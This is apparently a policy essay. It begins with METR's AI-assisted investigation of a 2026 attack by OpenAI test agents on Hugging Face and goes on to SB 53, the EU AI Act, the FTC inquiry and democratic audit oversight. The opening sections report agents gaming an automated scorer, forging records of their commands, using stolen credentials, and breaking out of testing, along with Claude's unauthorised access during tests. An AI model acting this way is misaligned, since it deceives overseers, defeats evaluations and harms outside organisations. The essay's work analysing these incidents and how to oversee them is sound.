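Three people could not read the transcripts in six days because they were often millions of tokens long. Instead, the three had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts and summarise what they found. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 in OpenAI credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check.

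METR gives three reasons why this could weaken its conclusions. The simplest is that the agents made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice some of the errors for a while and expect that others remain.

Sol's summaries could also be slanted. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another agent review the case, and it suggested that Sol's summary might have been too harsh. METR therefore thinks its examples may make the agents' behaviour look less deceptive, or more impressive and better coordinated, than it was.

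Finally, about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were Sol agents. METR found no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed. An audit in which Sol examines other Sol agents would score at most 1 out of 3 for shared components on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence. Another company's model would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's software process its confidential transcripts.

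Agents had also altered some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, they had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Every case found was an obvious small test, but the investigators could not rule out better forgeries. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control that they could feasibly have changed it. METR thinks such changes are unlikely because every attempt it saw to edit messages had failed.

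To test whether their data was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

Some of METR's findings are more reliable than others. It counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, which fits the 1,196 transcripts OpenAI found with a text search. Its estimate that about 700 of them joined the attack, and its account of why they joined, depend more on Sol's interpretation. An authority that wants to rely on those two findings should have people read a random sample of the transcripts in full.

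### Why California did not require a report

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold under SB 53, its law on advanced AI. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to a narrow definition centred on death, injury and catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-in.

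The closest match in SB 53 is probably the clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The agents tampered with records of their own actions, but METR found that they were nearly always trying to trick an automated scorer, not people. The clause also excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, though a lawyer could argue that this evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. Even then, the clause would apply only if the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

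Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho's newspaper, Mission Local, that the governor should have signed the earlier, broader bill he vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California may have a better case under SB 53's rule that large developers must follow their own safety frameworks. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation is unproven, and because it concerns a later release, a fine would not hold OpenAI to account for the break-in.

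### The first EU requests

The European Commission's enforcement powers began about three weeks after the attack. Its AI Office probably sent its first formal requests for information under those powers on 24 August, the date given by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The summary of Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese news site, gives 29 August. According to the commentary's full text, that was the day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that the office had sent them.

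Huxiu reports that the recipients of the requests included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers. The topics nonetheless fit the events of the summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that one topic was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech on 14 October, she also mentioned external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

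On the same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Anthropic incidents involved Claude's unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear from public accounts whether these were the August requests or later ones.

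In November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission still had to ask such basic questions, which suggests that the companies' published reports and earlier replies had not given it a complete picture.

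### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

Companies could argue that the AI Act does not apply to these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is someone who places such a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report serious incidents depend on these definitions. Huxiu concludes that these duties may not cover a dangerous model while its developer keeps it internal.

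The argument is strongest for OpenAI's unreleased model, which drove most of the attack and which OpenAI says it never intended to release. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released either before or after the attack, depending on the exact date in July. If Sol was already on the EU market at the time of the attack, the Commission could argue that OpenAI's duties covered the version it was testing, even though OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions.

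The Commission could also point to Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The companies could answer that this duty applies only to models that meet the definition. Both readings are plausible, and no court appears to have ruled on this.

The dispute should not stop the AI Office from asking questions. OpenAI and Anthropic are already providers because of the models they sell, and a company that cannot contain one model in a test may have similar problems with others. The exemption would matter much more if the Commission tried to fine OpenAI for something the unreleased model did.

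OpenAI may have chosen not to rely on the exemption when it reported the incident. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report to the Commission that the Act may not have required. Filing voluntarily would not settle whether OpenAI was required to file.

Civil society groups want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups ask the Commission to be ready to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market, and to develop the ability to check what companies tell it. The ability to check is more urgent, because an authority that depends on a company's own answers cannot know when to escalate.

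### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC enforces consumer protection law, so it could avoid the question of whether a model had been released. By early October it had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

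Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) gives more details from Curi's source, a person familiar with the inquiry. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and to make executives testify. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

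The marketing materials could matter most. The agents attacked another company, which makes it harder to show that they harmed OpenAI's customers. But if a company told customers that it tests its models in secure conditions and its internal records show otherwise, the FTC might allege deception, as it did in the Everalbum case.

The FTC can compel answers to questions that METR could not ask, such as who decided on 27 June that the test could continue. But the documents it collects may stay confidential unless it brings a case. As of early December, none of the three authorities appears to have imposed a fine or ordered a change because of the incident.

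### Was voluntary access good enough?

Critics of the investigation mostly fault how OpenAI set it up, not the investigators. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, praise the three researchers and credit OpenAI for inviting them. They object that a company with strong financial and institutional interests "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". OpenAI will also decide what to change, and could refuse to invite anyone after the next incident.

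One of the investigators, METR's Ajeya Cotra, agrees that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer data or bring in outsiders. By comparison, the US agency that investigates air crashes does not need an airline's permission to examine the evidence or publish its conclusions. Jackson and Ford also quote Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it depended heavily on AI.

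The case for voluntary access is that it quickly produced evidence that no authority is publicly known to have had at the time. The investigators arrived at OpenAI 26 days before the AI Office sent its first formal requests and 11 weeks before the FTC sent its subpoenas. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, found METR's report far more revealing than OpenAI's, which mostly confirmed what was already known.

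OpenAI's and METR's reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents thought the platform might hold solutions to their tasks. METR found that they already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. If METR is right, the agents were mainly trying to conceal cheating, which matters more than a search for solutions to a regulator assessing whether it can rely on a company's tests. METR's conclusion depends partly on Sol's analysis, but METR could support it with quotations from the agents' written reasoning.

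METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent", and it is a good one for speed and for sharing transcripts, but a poor one for deciding what to investigate. To show negligence, for example, the Commission would need to know what staff understood when they saw the early warnings. OpenAI has published some of this and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, but no outsider has publicly checked its account.

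A law could keep the advantages of early access without letting the company set the terms. After a serious incident, it could require the company to preserve its records and admit investigators chosen by a regulator. The investigators could begin with the agents' behaviour, as METR did, while the regulator added questions about the company's decisions and reviewed any redactions. The duty would have to cover models in testing and apply even if no one was injured, or it too would exclude the Hugging Face incident.

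## Oversight by parliaments, public auditors and citizens

If a regulator had chosen the investigators after the Hugging Face attack, it would also have decided what they looked for. Every AI audit requires decisions like this. The argument for democratic control over them has three premises:

1. Nobody can audit a system without choosing which harms count and how much risk is acceptable.
2. These choices are political, because some people bear the risk and others benefit from it.
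3. People who make political choices on everyone's behalf must answer to the public.

Whoever sets the criteria for an audit must therefore answer to the public. The opposing view is that technical safety should be left to experts whom politicians can't pressure, as it is in aviation and the approval of medicines.

### Where experts should decide

In 2021 the Dutch government had no basic requirements for its own algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote some. Its report *Understanding algorithms* (2021) found that the government's interests were central to its algorithms and that it took little account of ethics. The court later decided to fail any algorithm that still had a high risk on even one important point. Some of the algorithms that failed might have passed under a more lenient rule.

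Aviation experts make similar choices when they design airliners so that any single fault that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can calculate whether a design meets that standard, but the choice of a billion hours is a judgment.

Many decisions within an audit are not political, though. Once an authority has decided what fault rate to rule out and with what confidence, it can calculate how many clean test runs it needs. Choosing the fault rate is political, because a higher rate saves the company money but exposes more people to the fault. When the US Environmental Protection Agency lowered its limit for fine particles in the air, scientists could estimate how many people would die at each level, but they could not determine scientifically how many deaths to accept. Congress had already made part of that choice by requiring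 a limit that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety.

Public involvement takes time and work. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, points out that changing this one number took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. An AI safety threshold that took that long to set would probably be out of date before anyone applied it.

The best argument for insulating experts from politicians is that a minister might want to clear a popular product before an election or protect a favoured domestic company. But aviation and medicines regulators are still subject to democratic control, because legislators write the standards, such as the rule that a medicine must be safe and effective, and can question the officials who apply them. These examples support keeping politicians out of individual results more than letting experts choose the criteria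 alone. The public can also see from air crashes when aviation experts have failed, whereas a hiring model can reject people unfairly for years without anyone noticing.

Caputo describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which governments need expertise to manage complex technology, but that expertise makes their decisions harder for courts, legislators and the public to check. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Congress probably couldn't give that protection to the head of a new AI regulator. This would make it clearer who was responsible for the regulator, but a president could also dismiss its head over an unwelcome finding.

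Democratic control is therefore justified for audit criteria and thresholds, but not for individual results. Legislators should decide which harms an audit must cover and roughly how much risk to accept. Experts should propose the exact thresholds, design the tests and judge the results, which ministers should not be able to change.

### What each body can do

| Who | What they can do | Where their power stops |
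|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee | Summon witnesses, question ministers, and press for changes to budgets and laws | Members can rarely check technical evidence themselves, and a majority may protect its own government |
| Public audit office | Examine government systems and publish the results | It usually cannot order a fix or audit a private AI developer |
| Inspector general | Investigate an agency from the inside | The agency can reject the recommendations |
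| Ombudsman | Investigate complaints from the public | Recommendations are usually not binding |
| Anyone using a freedom-of-information law | Obtain documents the government already has | The law has exemptions, and cannot produce a test result that nobody recorded |
| Journalists and civil society groups | Reveal problems, campaign and sue | They cannot compel answers without a court |

A parliamentary committee has the strongest powers because parliament can change the law, but the committee has to notice a problem before it can use them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) draws on the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz, who compared regular inspections to police patrols and complaints from outsiders to fire alarms. They argued that legislators prefer to wait for complaints because inspections take a lot of effort. Automated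 audits could reduce that effort, but a committee would still need staff to read the results.

A member of parliament may also ask a minister about a system for which the minister isn't responsible. In 2021 Rotterdam's municipal audit office warned that the city's model for predicting welfare fraud might be using people's sex and neighbourhood. Renske Leijten, a member of the national parliament, asked the government about local algorithms. According to the trade magazine Compact, the minister declined to order a central investigation, partly because municipalities were responsible for investigating their own systems.

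Inspectors general in the United States report to both the head of their agency and Congress. They can subpoena documents from contractors, which helps when a vendor built the AI system. But the president can dismiss them, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 in one night.

Journalists can find systems that no official body knows to ask about. According to a Politico article in the AI Incident Database, the Dutch news outlets Trouw and RTL Nieuws revealed in 2020 that the tax authorities had kept secret blacklists of possible fraudsters for two decades. People on the lists could not find out why they were listed or defend themselves. An ombudsman who waits for complaints would have had trouble discovering the lists, because people rarely complain about something they don't know exists.

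Publicity does not compensate the people harmed. Amnesty International wrote in its report on the tax authorities' risk model that the victims had "no effective remedies" (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Campaigners can sometimes get a remedy by suing. Amnesty and other groups lost a case in September 2021, when a Dutch court let border police keep using ethnicity when selecting people for extra checks, but they won on appeal in 2023.

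### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) applied its criteria to nine algorithms that government bodies were using. It chose algorithms with a large effect on people or businesses and a high chance of misuse, according to its report *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). For each one, its auditors answered questions about responsibility, the model and its data, privacy, and IT security, including ethical questions in all four areas. They then scored the risk that remained after the organisation's safeguards.

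| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driving test agency | Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to the owners of vehicles | Passed |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Tells municipalities which welfare payments to check | Passed |
| Enterprise agency | Scores applications for COVID-19 business support by risk | Failed, mainly on IT security |
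| Benefits office | Helps decide applications for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT security |
| Social insurance bank | Helps decide applications for state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT security |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several points, including no check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed on several points, including control of outsourced work |
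| Identity data office | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed on several points, including control of outsourced work |

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that the identity data office couldn't check whether its photo software still worked as intended, because it had not agreed clear terms with its supplier. The report warns that this could lead to discrimination. It also found that the police had collected data on people's nationality but did not use it in their calculations.

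The court deliberately looked for risky algorithms, so these results do not show that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are unsafe. All three algorithms that passed were technically simple. A pass meant only that the organisation had taken steps to limit the main risks, not that the court had checked whether the algorithm's decisions were right.

The court also reported that the benefits office needed more staff to check applications after it stopped using its discriminatory risk model in 2020. The social insurance bank had tested a model to detect misuse of personal care budgets, with promising results, but the minister stopped the trial because using the model nationwide required a change in the law. By early 2022 the government still hadn't decided whether to propose one.

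The minister for digital policy promised to work with the organisations on the problems. But the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with that promise. Members of parliament then sent the government written questions. The answers, in a document from the Tweede Kamer (the lower house), show that every local police team in the country had access to the crime predictions.

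In September 2024, more than two years after the audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer (2024) told parliament that it still rated the migration search algorithm's remaining risk as high and was auditing the algorithm again. The audit office could keep examining the problem and reporting it to parliament, but only the minister could order the migration service to fix it.

Parliament also needs to know which systems exist. In October 2024 the Dutch court of audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer, published a survey that found AI in use or under trial at 70 government bodies (DutchNews.nl, 2024). Most of the systems were officially classed as low-risk. The court warned that organisations have an incentive to avoid the high-risk label because it brings strict duties under the EU AI Act. A parliamentary committee that asks only about high-risk systems may therefore miss those whose risk officials have rated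 too low.

### A police algorithm in 2026

In May 2026 the court published an audit of iTrechter, software that Dutch police use to look for suspicious behaviour in data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. The police write profiles of criminal behaviour, and a vehicle that matches one produces a "hit". Officers then decide whether to follow it up, and a single hit is not enough to justify using police powers.

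The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* examined 48 risks in how a motorway patrol team uses iTrechter, and found that the police at least partly controlled most of them. A prosecutor must approve each profile, and no profile can stay in use for more than a year. But the police had not carried out the data protection assessment the law requires, and had no procedure for checking whether a profile unfairly affected groups it did not name. They had also been trying for five years to replace the outdated software, which could fail beyond repair.

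The most serious gap for an auditor is that the police did not track what happened after a hit on the motorway team's profiles. Nobody knows how many hits officers followed up, or how many of those uncovered a crime. The profiles' false-hit rate is therefore unknown, even though a false hit can lead police to stop an innocent driver.

Parliament's digital affairs committee put written questions to the court, which answered on 9 June. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) clarifies points that the audit report had left vague. For example, the report stated that the police had not properly justified the use of personal data in "some" profiles. The court told the committee that this meant about half of the profiles it had examined.

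The answers also show the limits of relying on an auditor. In more than a dozen, the court said it had not investigated all or part of what the committee asked about. When members asked how to get a better view of the justice ministry's IT security, the court told them it was up to parliament to question the minister. It also declined to advise whether government bodies should have one digital workplace or two, because it considered this a political choice.

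The court made political choices when it decided which risks matter in an algorithm. It consulted many government organisations about the criteria they would later have to meet. A parliamentary committee could hold a public hearing on such criteria every few years and recommend changes, while leaving the court free to choose its cases and reach its own conclusions.

### What public registers leave out

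A public algorithm register is a list of the systems a government uses, usually with a short description of each. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the register of an unnamed Dutch city, which listed 18 systems in use and two no longer in use. They asked staff from the city, a municipal ombudsman and two civil society groups what they could learn from the entry for Avola, software that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits.

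The ombudsman's staff learned from the register entry what data the Avola software used, which laws it applied, and that a caseworker made the final decision. The entry also showed that the city had assessed the software's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but it recorded only "Yes" for each assessment and gave no results. One staff member thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The staff were less interested in how the system worked than in what happened to the person applying for benefits, which the register hardly covered.

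In the Netherlands, city councils appoint municipal ombudsmen, and the city must cooperate with their investigations, so an ombudsman could ask for the missing documents. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment, which a freedom-of-information request would also have produced. They found no evidence of violations, but also little that an ombudsman could check. In the section on error rates, officials had written that errors do happen, "but it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The assessment mentioned legal tests of the software without describing them.

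The city may also handle complaints one at a time, in which case nobody would notice if Avola made the same mistake in many cases. De Troya and colleagues raised this as a possibility but did not observe it, and their study had only eight participants. An ombudsman could reduce the risk by asking the city each year for all complaints about Avola and looking for patterns.

Canada's first federal AI register, from November 2025, is much larger, with 409 entries from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all of them for *Bureaucratic Silences* and found that about 86 percent of the systems were for government employees. Many entries described the efficiency officials hoped for, but few explained how staff learned to use a system or what they should do when it was wrong. About a quarter did not specify the data involved.

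An internal system can still have serious effects on the public. Canada's border agency uses a tool called Fuzzy Search to flag travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 government collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost no information on how officers review a flag, so a traveller can't tell whether the flag was only a suggestion or automatically led to a search. Chinook, a tool immigration officials have used to process visa applications, is not listed under that name.

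Das and colleagues describe the result as "visibility without contestability". They studied only the descriptions of the systems, so some agencies may train and supervise their staff better than their entries suggest. Other laws can provide a way to appeal even if the list does not, but people can use those laws only if they know that a system affected their case.

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since 2020. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 memorandum added duties to notify people and let them opt out, but its 2025 replacement removed both duties while keeping the lists and the right to appeal. That right is of little use to someone who never learns that AI was involved. Gaikwad and colleagues also found that a North Carolina state framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but creates no enforceable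 right.

Registers still have benefits. Researchers would have had much more trouble noticing that Chinook was missing if Canada had published no list. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier work that found registers can lead organisations to take stock of their systems and risks. Registers would be more useful to an ombudsman if each entry linked to the full assessment and listed the version tested, the measured error rates and the office that handles complaints.

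### Citizens and the choice of criteria

Citizens can help set criteria instead of waiting to complain. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and a health research centre in Manchester ran two citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester. The organisers chose 18 people for each jury to roughly reflect the wider population. Over five days, the jurors heard from experts and considered how to weigh an AI system's accuracy against its ability to explain its answers.

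The jurors compared three imaginary systems. The least accurate could explain its answers fully, the most accurate could not explain them at all, and the third was in between. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, the jurors favoured accuracy. For hiring and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. The organisers' study, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), reports that jurors wanted explanations partly because these could help people improve their chances next time and help others find bias.

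Criteria for a hiring audit could therefore require useful explanations as well as accurate results. The jurors' conclusions were not binding, but the regulator used them, along with discussions with industry, when it worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions. The guidance is not a statutory code, so a company does not break the law simply by departing from it.

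The exercise has other weaknesses. Thirty-six people cannot represent a country. The organisers also set the jurors' options, and a real company might be able to build a system that is both accurate and easy to explain. Even so, the juries showed that informed members of the public want different standards for different uses, which an expert panel could not have shown.

Gaikwad and colleagues note that most efforts to involve the public in AI only inform or consult people. In the Dutch city, officials lacked the capacity to involve residents in assessing Avola. A legislature could give a jury more influence, without letting it make law, by requiring the regulator to reply publicly to each recommendation and explain any it rejects. The jury should consider questions that people can answer from their own experience and values, such as whether wrongly rejecting a job applicant is worse than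 wrongly shortlisting one. Experts can then turn the answers into thresholds.

### What can stay secret

Some audit findings are dangerous to publish. A report that a model can break into a certain kind of network may help attackers if it includes the method. But officials and companies can use security as an excuse to hide mistakes, so the law should specify who can see what.

| Information | Who should see it |
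|---|---|
| The auditor, the criteria, the model version and the date | Everyone |
| The overall result and the audit's error rates | Everyone, unless the result itself would help an attacker |
| Methods for causing serious harm, and security flaws that nobody has fixed | The regulator and a committee whose members and staff can see classified material |
| Names and other personal details in transcripts | Only the investigators who need them |
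| Facts that would merely embarrass a company or minister | Everyone |

The iTrechter audit shows that much of this is practical. The court reported which risks the police controlled well without publishing the profiles, which criminals could have used to avoid detection.

A committee with security clearance may still not receive the evidence. Malik and colleagues examined whether oversight bodies in six countries, including the UK, the US and India, could be notified when their government authorised an autonomous cyber weapon. They concluded that at most one could lawfully receive such notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude information about particular operations still under way. Military operations are more sensitive than most AI audits, but a law on secret audits could easily contain the same gap. Such a law should expressly let the committee see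 findings about systems still in use and cases still open.

Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify the committee within 72 hours of authorising such a weapon. The committee could then hold a closed session to question the technical staff who reviewed the decision. An agency can easily write a reassuring summary, but its staff would have more trouble giving consistent false answers to detailed questions. Nobody has tested this idea directly. If an audit found something dangerous, the committee could question the people who ran the tests as well as the officials who received the report.

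The government should not control when an oversight committee's conclusions are published. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can require secret information from the intelligence agencies, but the prime minister reviews its reports before publication. The committee sent the prime minister its report on Russia in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, after a general election.

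A committee could publish a short record of each secret finding to show that it has acted. The record would give the date the committee received the report, the date it questioned witnesses, whether it asked for changes and the deadline for a reply. The committee could also publish a hash of the report on the day it arrived, so that anyone could check that the text hadn't changed when the committee released it. If the released version leaves anything out, a public audit office with access to the original could check the hash and confirm that the deletions cover only what the law allows to be kept secret.

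The hash would not prove that anyone had read the report, and a committee could hold a hearing without asking a useful question. The record should therefore also state how many findings remain unresolved and how long each has been unresolved. If a dangerous fault has been unresolved for eight months and the committee has not questioned anyone about it, voters and journalists can ask why without knowing what the fault is.
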